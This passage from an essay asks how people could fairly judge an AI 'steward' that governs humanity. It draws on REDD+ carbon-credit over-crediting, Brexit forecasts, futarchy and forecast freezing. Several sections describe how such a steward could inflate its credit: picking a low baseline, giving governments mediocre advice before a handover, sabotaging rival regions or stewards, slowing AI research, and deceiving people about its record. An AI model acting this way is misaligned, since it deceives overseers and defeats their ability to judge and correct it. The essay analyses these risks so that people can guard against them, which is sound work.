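40 = −20 + (170 − 110)

A steward therefore gains a point of credit for every point by which forecasters underestimate how well people would do without it. Nothing in the governed world would reveal the mistake, because the recorded outcome would be 150 whether or not the forecast was right.

Both forecasts are plausible. Reaching 110 in twenty years takes growth of about 0.5 percent a year, and reaching 170 takes about 2.7 percent. If welfare moved like income per person, both would fall inside the 90 percent range implied by Christensen and colleagues' long-run forecasts. Cohen objected that Nozick had compared property with too poor an alternative. But even if everyone agrees that the right alternative to the steward is a humanity that governs itself with AI tools, they can still give the steward far too much credit by expecting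 too little of that humanity.

### Forest-carbon credits

Sellers of forest-carbon credits have been in the steward's position for years, and researchers can check their forecasts against forests that nobody was paid to protect. Under REDD+ schemes (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), a project protects a tropical forest and sells credits, each standing for one tonne of carbon dioxide that would otherwise have entered the atmosphere. Verra, the largest certifier of these credits, gives the example of a forest that would have released 50 tonnes without the project but releases only 10, so the project can sell 40 tonnes of reductions.

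Auditors check the actual deforestation, the 10, after the event. The 50 is a forecast, usually based on past deforestation in a reference area that the seller picked. Sellers could keep the same forecast for ten years, and the more deforestation they predicted, the more credits they could sell.

West, Börner and colleagues (2020), in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, compared 12 projects with synthetic controls built from similar rural properties. Only four projects had consistently less deforestation than their synthetic controls, and for only one of these was the gap larger than placebo tests would produce by chance. Nearly all the projects had based their deforestation forecasts on historical trends, which included years of very heavy clearing. But from 2004 to 2012 Brazil's government greatly reduced deforestation across the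 Amazon. The forecasts did not account for this, so sellers could claim credit for the government's reductions.

The results were also poor outside Brazil. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) covers 26 sites in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries, and reports some evidence of reduced deforestation at six. For the 18 projects where justified credits could be calculated, developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, but only about 5.5 million, or 6.2 percent, matched real reductions. The version published in the journal *Science* puts the share at 6.1 percent, according to Third World Network's *Study suggests that carbon offset projects not as beneficial as claimed* (2024). These countries had no nationwide fall in deforestation like Brazil's, so unexpected government success can't explain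 the gap.

Many projects did protect forest. An earlier study of 40 projects, *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, found 47 percent less deforestation inside them than in matched patches of forest elsewhere. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations covering 44 projects, and 36 of these had less deforestation than their controls. But in total the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations support. A few very large projects account for most of the excess, and the ratio falls to about 4 without the nine biggest.

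A project can halve deforestation and still claim to have saved several times as much forest as it did, because only a small share of the forest would have been lost each year without the project. In the 17 projects with the fullest records, the typical project saved about 0.18 percent of its forest a year but claimed 0.95 percent. A steward judged against a similarly pessimistic baseline could do people good and still get five times the credit it deserves.

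### The industry's objections

The controversy helped reduce the value of the voluntary carbon market by more than a billion dollars in 2023, and the industry disputed the research. Verra objected that West's synthetic controls matched forests on simple physical features, such as slope and distance from towns, and ignored farming practices and other local causes of deforestation. It also argued that the control areas probably faced little threat, whereas developers choose forests that are in danger. Verra's *Response to new West et al study in Science magazine* adds that the 2023 study covered only 24 of its 93 registered projects.

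Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, go further. Six of the eleven authors work for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and another sits on an advisory group for Verra's standard, but their criticisms deserve an answer on their merits. One concerns the satellite data. If the data detect a share R_d of real clearing and wrongly mark a share R_f of standing forest as cleared, then

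measured difference = true difference × (R_d − R_f)

One field study implies that in the drier parts of Africa, R_d is 0.19 and R_f is 0.08. A project there that stopped all deforestation would appear to have stopped only 11 percent of it. In wet tropical forest, R_d is 0.83 and R_f is 0.002, so the data would understate a project's effect by 17 percent.

They also found that some comparison areas were poorly matched. For a project in Congolese rainforest, three of the four areas were mostly savanna. When they removed one filter from the procedure for choosing these areas, the result reversed for seven sites. They also found two calculation errors, one of which was counting the credits that developers had expected instead of the smaller number they received. Correcting both errors raises the share of real credits from 6.1 percent to 9.8 percent.

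The arithmetic matters least, since it still leaves nine-tenths of the credits unsupported. The poor matches are more serious, and they make the estimate for that Congolese project hard to trust. But other teams have found over-crediting with different data and methods. Swinfield and colleagues compared a European satellite dataset with the sellers' own maps of 36 projects and found more deforestation in the European data (a median of 0.26 percent a year, against 0.17 percent). Mitchard and colleagues criticised a different dataset, so this comparison doesn't answer their criticism of the 6 percent figure, but it does show that the wider finding isn't just a product of bad satellite data.

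Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, addressed the complaint about missing local causes by asking how strong a hidden cause would have to be to justify the sellers' claims. The strongest cause they could measure was how easily people can reach a forest. Five of the 23 projects had claimed less than they achieved. A hidden cause as strong as accessibility would justify the claims of another five, and one three times as strong would still leave six projects with excessive claims. No one has suggested what such a strong cause might be. But a cause twice as strong as accessibility would justify the claims of 15 of the 23, so the test is more convincing about the group than about any one project.

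Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, reviewed other kinds of credits as well, including those for efficient cookstoves and wind power. They estimate that less than 16 percent of the credits they investigated represent real reductions. Their figure for avoided deforestation is among the higher ones:

| Estimate | Share of forest claims that were real |
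|---|---|
| West and colleagues, six countries, credits expected | 6% |
| The published version, with the corrections by Mitchard and colleagues | 10% |
| Swinfield and colleagues, 44 projects | 9% |
| Probst and colleagues, avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, 23 projects | 26% |

These estimates are not independent, because the teams studied many of the same projects and West is an author of three of the papers. It is unclear whether sellers overstated their results fourfold or more than tenfold, but even the most favourable estimate implies that about three quarters of the claimed benefit came from the forecast.

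### How a baseline ends up too low

Sellers could choose among four approved forecasting methods, most of which had their own options. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, used these methods to make seven baselines for each of four real projects. On average, a project's highest baseline was more than 14 times its lowest. For one Brazilian project, switching algorithms within a single approved method raised forecast deforestation over the first five years from 320 hectares to 8,713. Of the 28 baselines, 23 were lower than the one the project's developer had used.

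The same freedom to choose a forecast would help a steward even if every available forecast were unbiased. Suppose seven teams independently estimate how people would have done without the steward, and their errors have a standard deviation of 20 points on the welfare index. The lowest of the seven estimates will be about 27 points too low on average. If the steward had no effect but published only that estimate, it would be credited with an improvement of about 27 points on average.

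A forecaster can also take evidence from the wrong place. One project in Peru used the forest right next to it as its reference area, but that forest was much easier to get in and out of. The average journey to healthcare took about 14 hours from there and more than 25 hours from the project. Across the 17 projects with mapped reference areas, Swinfield and colleagues found that these areas were generally easier to reach and already less forested than the projects. A steward's supporters would make a similar mistake if they predicted humanity's future from its worst-governed countries.

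Starting the comparison in a crisis also lowers the baseline, so the steward gets credit for an ordinary recovery that is just regression to the mean. The bias gets worse if the people who benefit can choose the start date. Newer forest schemes base their forecasts on a whole region's deforestation over the previous five or six years, so sellers can no longer pick the reference areas. But Swinfield and colleagues warn that regions may join just when they expect deforestation to fall. Similarly, an AI that could predict recoveries better than people do could offer to take charge just before one.

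Leaving out the AI tools that people would have had may cause the largest error. In the opening example, 110 could be a reasonable forecast for people without advanced AI, and 170 the true figure for people with it. Forecasters could include AI and still make much the same mistake by assuming that people would keep the tools they had on the day of the handover. Even a good forecast of what people could do with those tools would probably be far too low after ten years of rapid progress.

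A steward can also lower the baseline by harming the people it is compared with, for example by buying up the AI chips that a self-governing region needs. West and colleagues see the same danger for forests, since someone could damage control areas on purpose if payments depended on deforestation there.

The damage could even come before the handover. Landowners who expect a forest scheme to start may clear more trees first, which raises the baseline rate of deforestation. An AI that hopes to become the steward may already be advising human governments. If it gives them mediocre advice, people's record with AI tools will look poor, and that record would be the best available evidence of how they would have done without a handover.

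### Deceit and honest error

A forecast of 110 is 60 points too low whether the forecaster lied or made a mistake. West and colleagues suggest that forest developers may have relied too heavily on alarming past trends, failed to update their forecasts, or inflated them to sell more credits. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations. West et al. (2025) write in *Demystifying voluntary carbon credits* that the flexible rules left "ample room for manipulation", but this is only weak evidence that any particular developer manipulated a forecast.

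Swinfield and colleagues found significant over-crediting in 32 of the 42 projects they could test, and only three of the 44 had claimed less than they achieved. Such one-sided errors are suspicious because honest forecasters should err in both directions, though honest forecasts can also produce them if people act only on the pessimistic ones.

Suppose many countries would each reach 150 points under their own governments. Each gets an honest forecast, with errors that have a standard deviation of 20 points, and hands power to an AI steward only if the forecast is below 130. About 16 percent of the countries will do so, and their forecasts will average about 120. If these countries also reach 150 under their stewards, the stewards will get about 30 points of credit on average for changing nothing, even though the forecasts for all the countries together were right on average. Forest projects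 probably went through a similar selection, since a landowner with an unusually high baseline had more to gain from joining.

How people should respond to the steward depends on whether it made an error or deceived them. If it honestly underestimated them, it might accept a better forecast and change its mind. If it chose the forecast to make itself look good, people have reason to doubt everything else it reports, including the 150. They could learn more about whether it was deceitful from the forecasts it rejected than from the one it published.

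### Disasters that did not happen

A steward's supporters may defend a low forecast by pointing to disasters that people might have brought on themselves, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague. Say the chance of a global catastrophe is 1 percent a year under people, and supporters claim that the steward has cut it to 0.1 percent. A sceptic thinks it is still 1 percent. After n years without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the supporters by a likelihood ratio of

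(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ

The likelihood ratio in favor of the supporters' claim is about 1.1 after ten quiet years and 2.5 after a hundred. Someone who started out undecided should be 52 percent confident in the claim after ten quiet years and 71 percent after a hundred. Reaching a ratio of 20, which many people would consider strong evidence, would take about 330 years.

Even these figures favour the steward, because they assume that the risk under people was 1 percent. Quiet years under a steward are evidence only about the risk under the steward. Another sceptic might say that the risk is now 0.1 percent but was 0.1 percent under people too, so the steward has prevented almost nothing. Quiet years are as likely on that view as on the view that the steward cut the risk from 1 percent, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however long the peace lasts. The steward's credit for averting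 disasters therefore depends on prior beliefs about the risk under people.

That belief can determine whether the steward is judged to have done good or harm. In the opening example, suppose people would have reached 170 if they avoided catastrophe, and a catastrophe at any time in the twenty years would have taken the index to zero. The steward reaches 150 if it avoids catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe under the steward is 0.1 percent a year, so its expected result is 147.

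| Yearly risk under people | Expected index under people | Steward's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 167 | −20 |
| 0.3% | 160 | −13 |
| 1% | 139 | +8 |
| 2% | 113 | +34 |

The steward breaks even if the risk with people in charge is about 0.7 percent a year. The historical record is too short to distinguish between risks this small, so we can't use it to determine whether the true figure is higher or lower.

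In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) estimated the chance of a catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert estimate was 20 percent, and the median superforecaster estimate was 9 percent. Spread evenly over the period, these come to about 0.3 and 0.1 percent a year. The gap was proportionally wider for human extinction, at 6 percent against 1 percent, and months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

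By either group's estimate of catastrophe, the steward in the example did harm. The estimates are four years old, and the same people might give higher figures today because AI has advanced so much since then. But part of the danger they had in mind was that people would lose control of AI. A handover doesn't automatically remove that danger, because an AI with bad goals could do at least as much damage after people had given it power.

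A steward could offer better evidence than years without disaster by pointing to particular disasters that it stopped. If it raided a laboratory that was making a dangerous virus, outsiders could examine the virus. They would still have to estimate whether the virus would have escaped and whether human police would have found it in time. Before 2000, Americans spent around $100 billion to keep computers from misreading the new date. Little went wrong in the United States, or in Italy and South Korea, where people had spent far less. Some of the American effort was therefore probably unnecessary, although other countries may have benefited from software that Americans had fixed. Outsiders could not make this kind of comparison under a world steward, because no country would be outside its protection.

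### Whether a handover need only beat the alternative

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives the most developed argument based on the premise that the human future will be poor. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought. He wants people to give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. Some readers will worry that such AIs would pursue something alien to human values. Adelstein answers in part that the future will probably be far from ideal anyway, so a handover "must only beat the alternative".

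He describes three possible futures. In an optimal world, society pursues the right values. In a compromise world, it balances the most reasonable moral views. In an unguided world, nobody steers towards either, much as today. He guesses that a successful handover would lead to one of the first two and that continued human control would lead to the unguided world. He also guesses that a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of the value of a compromise. By his estimate, if humans keep control, they will probably miss more than 99 percent of the future's potential value.

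His pessimism has several sources. Almost every past society did terrible things without seeing them as wrong, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. He thinks we may already be making such a mistake about wild animals, and could make a much larger one about digital minds, which might eventually far outnumber people. People also tend to ignore inconvenient moral conclusions. For example, many who decide that eating meat is wrong still eat it. And he expects human values to drift over long periods towards whatever spreads most easily, which may be neither what we value now nor what is right.

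Bentham's Bulldog also considers having humanity keep power and use AI as an adviser. He supports this for a transitional period, but expects it to do worse than a handover once AIs are much wiser than people. Letting people overrule such an AI would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People would take the advice they found easy to accept, so they would keep the errors they were most attached to. Human decisions might also be too slow. But he thinks people should first find strong evidence that the AIs are aligned and test them on smaller decisions, and that an early handover should be reversible.

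Bentham's Bulldog is right that a handover can be worthwhile without being ideal, since it only has to make Y(steward) larger than Y(alternative). But this argument is only as strong as its forecast of Y(alternative). Suppose a handover that goes well is worth 100 and one that goes badly is worth nothing. If continued human government is worth 10, a handover with an 11 percent chance of going well has the higher expected value. If human government is worth 60, the chance has to be above 60 percent. He says people should be sure about alignment first, which is a much higher standard than 11 percent. But he makes an exception if "the alternative is worse", and anyone with a pessimistic enough forecast could use that exception to justify handing power to an AI they had good reason to distrust.

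He also compares a handover "done correctly" with the human future he actually expects. It would be fairer to compare what he expects from each, including handovers that go wrong, or to compare the best version of each. His safeguards would make a bad handover less likely, but people might apply them badly, especially if they are as careless about hard moral questions as he believes.

The forecast also depends on how he measures value. He thinks most of what is at stake lies in distant space, where future civilisations could create vast numbers of happy minds. A human future could miss 99 percent of that value and still give everyone on Earth a long and excellent life. Someone who cares mainly about the welfare index could accept much of his account and still expect people to reach 170.

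Pessimism about people may nevertheless be correct. In the Brazilian forests, West and colleagues found one project, Suruí, whose forecast of deforestation was lower than the deforestation in its synthetic control. The moral record that Bentham's Bulldog describes is also bad. But people abolished slavery in law almost everywhere and gave women the vote without a wiser ruler forcing them to. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that human decisions have improved dramatically, and doubts only that they will improve fast enough. That doubt is a prediction about the pace of change, and developers of forest projects in Brazil got such a prediction badly wrong when they assumed that the government would do no better than before.

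People can test his prediction only while they still govern. If they keep power for another ten years with very capable AI advisers, they will find out how often they take good advice, including advice about animals and digital minds. But waiting can also add risk, and how much it adds depends on the same forecast. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent a year under people and 0.1 percent under a steward, ten more years of human government raise the chance of a catastrophe in that time from about 1 percent to nearly 10 percent. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year under both, waiting adds no risk.

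## Fixing the baseline before the handover

A steward that writes its own baseline can make itself look good, as sellers of forest credits did. Before they hand over power, people could prevent this by publishing a forecast of how well they would do without a steward. The forecast might still be wrong, but nobody could change it later to suit the results.

### A procedure in five steps

1. List the outcomes that matter and say exactly how to measure each one.
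2. Commission several rival teams to forecast those outcomes for a humanity that governs itself and uses AI as a tool.
3. Publish the forecasts with their data and code, and freeze them.
4. State in advance how particular outside shocks will change the forecasts.
5. Have a body independent of the steward collect the results and score them on dates fixed beforehand.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score, and that a government agency may stop measuring something before a forecast about it comes due. A steward would probably run the statistics agencies, so people would need to keep paying for some surveys of their own. They should also measure how many important decisions people still make, because otherwise the steward could improve its score by taking those decisions away.

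For the fourth step, the teams could agree on a formula such as

baseline in year t = frozen forecast + Σ_k b_k × (shock k in year t − expected shock k)

where b_k is the effect of one unit of shock k on the outcome. If the teams agree that a volcanic eruption of a certain size would lower the welfare index by 2 points, and one occurs, a forecast of 130 becomes 128. Spruk, who found that a fall in the oil price could pass for an effect of sanctions on Iran, likewise argues that analysts should fix in advance how they measure exposure to such shocks. The list should include only shocks that the steward can neither cause nor prevent. A volcano qualifies, but a war doesn't, because keeping the peace is part of governing.

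If the handover goes ahead, the world that the frozen forecasts describe never comes about, so no one can find out whether a team forecast carelessly. One remedy is to publish the forecasts five years before the handover. People would still be governing themselves during those years, so the scoring body could check which teams had predicted them well.

### How the Brexit forecasts did

Economists tried something similar before Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, when many of them published forecasts of what leaving would do to the economy. Betting markets gave Leave only about a 30 percent chance, so relatively little of the effect should have come before the vote. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) compares the forecasts with nearly ten years of data.

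The long-run forecasts that the IMF collected in 2016 averaged a loss of around 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), but they varied widely. The economist Patrick Minford expected a gain of about 4 percent, while the Treasury's central estimate was a loss of 6.2 percent if Britain negotiated a trade deal.

Bloom and colleagues used two methods to estimate how Britain's economy would have done if it had stayed in the EU, which nobody can observe. First they compared Britain with 33 other rich countries, weighted in five ways. By early 2025, British GDP per person had grown 6 to 10 percent less than in these comparison groups, with an average gap of 8 percent. One of the five weightings, the synthetic control, gave the United States 61 percent of the weight, so that estimate depends heavily on America's strong growth.

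Another estimate uses a survey of about 7,000 firms to compare British firms that had close ties to the EU before the Brexit vote with firms that didn't. It puts the loss at 6 percent of GDP. This is probably too low, because it assumes that firms with no direct ties to the EU lost nothing. But the method better separates the effects of Brexit from those of the pandemic, since the firms most exposed to Brexit were not the ones that COVID-19 hit hardest. Bloomberg's *Brexit Hit to UK Economy Double Official Estimate, Study Finds* (2025) equates a loss of 6 to 8 percent with £180 billion to £240 billion.

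The verdict on the forecasters depends on when someone scores them:

| Year | Forecast loss of GDP | Later estimate of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.6% (Treasury, two years after the vote) | 1.7–2.5% |
| 2021 | About 4% (average long-run forecast) | 4–6% |
| 2025 | About 4% (average long-run forecast) | 6–8% |

The Treasury's short-run forecast also included a year-long recession, which never came. The estimate for 2018 comes from a synthetic control that Benjamin Born and three colleagues published in 2019. *The economic consequences of the Brexit Vote*, an earlier version, put the loss at 1.3 percent by the third quarter of 2017. A steward that could choose the scoring date could therefore choose the verdict, since a scorer would have called the forecasters alarmist in 2018, accurate in 2021, and too optimistic in 2025.

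Bloom and colleagues suggest that the long-run forecasts were too low partly because economists didn't expect leaving to take so long. Parliament repeatedly rejected the withdrawal agreement, and firms spent years not knowing what rules they would face. The forecasters modelled trade reasonably well but didn't model this political delay and uncertainty. Forecasts of a human-led world would need to allow for politics over a much longer period.

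Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, also puts the loss at 4 percent. According to Federal Trust's *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), that figure is an average of outside forecasts, so it doesn't independently support the early forecasts. A body scoring a steward would have to avoid this kind of circularity and be careful about whom it asks. About three quarters of the finance chiefs in the firm survey had disliked the referendum result, and managers whose firms later did badly might blame Brexit. Bloom and colleagues therefore rely mainly on facts about each firm from before the vote, such as the share of its sales that went to the EU.

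### What peers are for

The Brexit forecasters had an easier task than a steward's forecasters would, because they were predicting the difference between Britain leaving the EU and Britain staying. The procedure above requires a forecast of the level that people would reach. British output fell by about 10 percent in 2020, and anyone who compared it with a level forecast frozen in 2016 would have attributed the pandemic's effect to Brexit. No one had listed a pandemic among the shocks to adjust for. Comparing Britain with the 33 other countries removed much of this error, because the pandemic hit them too.

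In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström worked out when comparisons like this help an employer judge a worker. Suppose each worker's result is the sum of their own contribution, luck that everyone shares, and luck of their own. If shared luck has a standard deviation of σ_c and individual luck σ_ε, the variance due to luck is

judged alone: σ_c² + σ_ε²

judged against the average of n peers: σ_ε² × (1 + 1/n)

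With σ_c = 10, σ_ε = 5 and four peers, the comparison reduces the standard deviation from 11.2 points to 5.6. But if the workers share no luck, the standard deviation rises from 5 to 5.6, because the comparison only adds the peers' luck to the worker's own. Holmström showed that peers are worth using only when their results contain information about the luck they share with the worker.

A world steward has no peers, so all of the shared luck stays in its score. The list of shocks can remove only the luck that somebody anticipated. Dividing the world between two stewards would give each a peer, but the comparison would show only which was better, and each could improve its standing by sabotaging the other.

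### Forecasts over twenty-five years

There is surprisingly little evidence about how accurate forecasts are over decades. Some of the best comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 to predict world politics 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power, and the second group did the same for changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers with the Brier score

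(f − x)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged 0.034 and everyone else 0.057. Giving every country the same average probability would have scored about 0.08, though nobody could have known that average in advance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that, given a random pair of countries of which only one went nuclear within 25 years, the specialists' forecasts had about a 97 percent chance of ranking the two correctly, compared with 89 percent for the others' forecasts. But specialists in border disputes forecast border changes no better than anyone else (0.097 against 0.092), and as forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

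This counts against the view that forecasting 25 years ahead is hopeless, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could forecast human welfare that far ahead. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and only three countries on their list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. In Tetlock's larger study, whose forecasts reached at most five years ahead, experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation on economic indicators, which are much closer to what a steward's baseline would contain.

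The study also has some practical lessons for the teams. Its forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. On that scale, nobody could tell a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe from a 0.1 percent risk, though the judgement on a steward may depend on the difference. People also tend to underestimate how quickly small risks add up. A 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war becomes

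1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 63 percent

over a century, so the teams should state yearly risks and leave the compounding to a computer. Tetlock and colleagues would also have opposing schools of thought agree beforehand on bets that would count for or against each side. This would make it harder for the authors of a failed forecast to explain it away.

### How quickly forecasts involving AI go out of date

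The human-led baseline depends on how good people's AI tools become, and forecasts of that can go out of date within months. The AI Futures Project, a research group, regularly publishes its members' forecasts of when certain kinds of AI will arrive, including one good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that it was November 2027 by August. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, with an 80 percent range from June 2027 to October 2070.

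Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a more demanding milestone, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

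METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The revision is therefore better evidence of how fast informed opinion can change than of exactly how wrong the August forecast was. The group has also overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted in an earlier scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. But Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters were among the worst.

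To avoid underestimating people's AI tools, the teams could freeze a schedule of forecasts, with one for slow AI progress and higher ones for faster progress. After twenty years, the scoring body would use the forecast that matched the actual rate of progress. But the steward would have been in charge of AI research by then, and if it had held research back, it would be scored against a lower baseline. The schedule would therefore need to use the progress people would have made themselves, which is another counterfactual. Updating the forecasts until the day of the handover would help with the first few years but not with the last ten.

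### Betting on the handover

Prediction markets update constantly, and the economist Robin Hanson has proposed using them to make decisions, a system he calls futarchy. For a handover, people could run two markets on the welfare index in twenty years. The organisers would refund all bets in the first market if the handover doesn't happen, and all bets in the second if it does. If the index trades at 160 in the first market and 130 in the second, the 30-point difference is not necessarily the steward's effect.

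That would be a mistake, as the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight explains in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. The prices are forecasts of what will happen if traders learn that a handover took place, which isn't the same as what a handover would cause. Suppose there is an even chance of a great advance in AI. With it, the index will reach 170 whoever governs, and without it 120. If people hand over power in 80 percent of the cases with the advance and 20 percent of those without, the two prices should be

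with a handover: 0.8 × 170 + 0.2 × 120 = 160

without one: 0.2 × 170 + 0.8 × 120 = 130

The markets show a gap of 30 points even though the steward has no effect. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* makes the same point with a market on whether America would suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton became president. In its example, whether Kim Jong-un was still in power affected both the election and the risk of attack.

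Promising to do whatever the market recommends doesn't obviously solve the problem. In one of Dynomight's examples, traders bet on whether each of two coins will land heads. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59 percent likely) or always lands tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. A trader should pay more for B, because if other traders find out that it always lands tails, its price will fall and she will get her money back. Contracts on a steward that might be wonderful or terrible could likewise trade above contracts on a steadier human government that is better on average.

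One commenter replied that this reasoning fails for bids large enough to decide which coin the organisers flip, so the market might still pick the right option even if it misprices the losing one. That may be true, but estimating the steward's effect requires both prices to be right.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices can mislead when the people deciding know things that traders don't. He would let insiders trade and would announce the decision just before making it, though a random decision would also work. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he imagines rolling two dice and, if both show one, letting a coin toss decide. Traders could then bet on what would happen in that case, where only the coin determines the choice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) similarly notes that always choosing the option with the best forecast can fail to reward honest forecasts, while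 a suitable random rule can reward them.

For a handover, the dice would create a 1 in 36 chance that a coin toss decides who governs humanity, and even people who like the idea in theory might balk at that. Traders would also have to wait twenty years for their payouts, under a steward that might control both the currency and the welfare index, and they could never collect on a bet that humanity will be destroyed. Market prices could still be a useful forecast to freeze alongside the teams' own, though the same doubts about whether they measure an effect would apply.

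### A range instead of a number

Frozen forecasts will disagree, and averaging them hides how much. The economist Charles Manski has argued for decades that analysts should instead report every answer consistent with assumptions they can defend. Suppose the welfare index under the steward is 150, as before, and the index can only run from 0 to 200. With no other assumptions, the steward's effect could be anything from −50 to +150. If everyone also accepts that people would have reached between 110 and 170, the effect lies between

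150 − 170 = −20 and 150 − 110 = +40

The sign of the effect is not identified, so nobody can say whether the steward helped. Using the midpoint of the forecasts, 140, as the baseline would give a gain of 10 points, but that estimate is correct only if the midpoint is the right baseline. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

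The steward did good if people would have stayed below 150 without it, which means growth of less than about 2.05 percent a year. That rate is very close to the median long-run forecast for world income, so reasonable people could easily disagree about whether the steward did good.

The years between publishing the forecasts and handing over power could narrow the range. The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth developed a method for studies that compare a treated group with an untreated one. They assume that the gap between the groups would not have drifted much faster after the treatment than it did before. Applied to a forecast, the assumption is

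yearly change in the error after the handover ≤ M × largest yearly change before it

Suppose the central forecast for year twenty is 130, and before the handover the error never changed by more than 0.8 points in a year. With M = 1, the error could grow to 0.8 × 20 = 16 points, so people would have reached between 114 and 146 without the steward. The steward's effect would then lie between +4 and +36, and we could say it helped. That conclusion fails once M reaches its breakdown value of 20/16, or 1.25. This is uncomfortably low, because if AI tools improved much faster after the handover than before, the error could easily grow more than 25 percent faster than its earlier maximum rate.

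### Crediting only what exceeds the highest baseline

A cautious scoring body could credit the steward only with results above the highest plausible baseline. If that baseline is 170, the steward gets no credit for a result of 150 and 10 points for a result of 180. This rule never gives a steward too much credit as long as the true counterfactual lies within the plausible range.

The rule could reject a very good steward. If people would have reached only 110 without the steward, it made them 40 points better off but gets no credit. Opponents could also make the rule impossible to satisfy by publishing an absurdly high forecast. The scoring body could guard against this by deciding in advance which forecasts count as plausible, perhaps by excluding teams that forecast badly before the handover.

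How much caution is reasonable depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose people are still deciding, and somehow know that the steward would take the index to 150. For each choice, the table gives the number of points they would lose compared with the better choice, which economists call regret:

| Choice | If people alone would reach 110 | If people alone would reach 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over | 0 | 20 |
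| Keep power | 40 | 0 |

Manski often recommends choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that option is handing over, since its largest regret is 20 points, compared with 40 for not handing over. He also points out that dividing people between two uncertain treatments can make the largest regret smaller. If two-thirds of humanity lived under the steward, and neither group affected the other, the regret would be about 13 points whether the steward turned out better or worse. People would also learn from comparing the two groups.

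The objection to the cautious rule is strong when people know what the steward will do, but before a handover they don't. If the steward might take the index to 0, handing over could lose 170 points, while keeping power could still lose at most 40.
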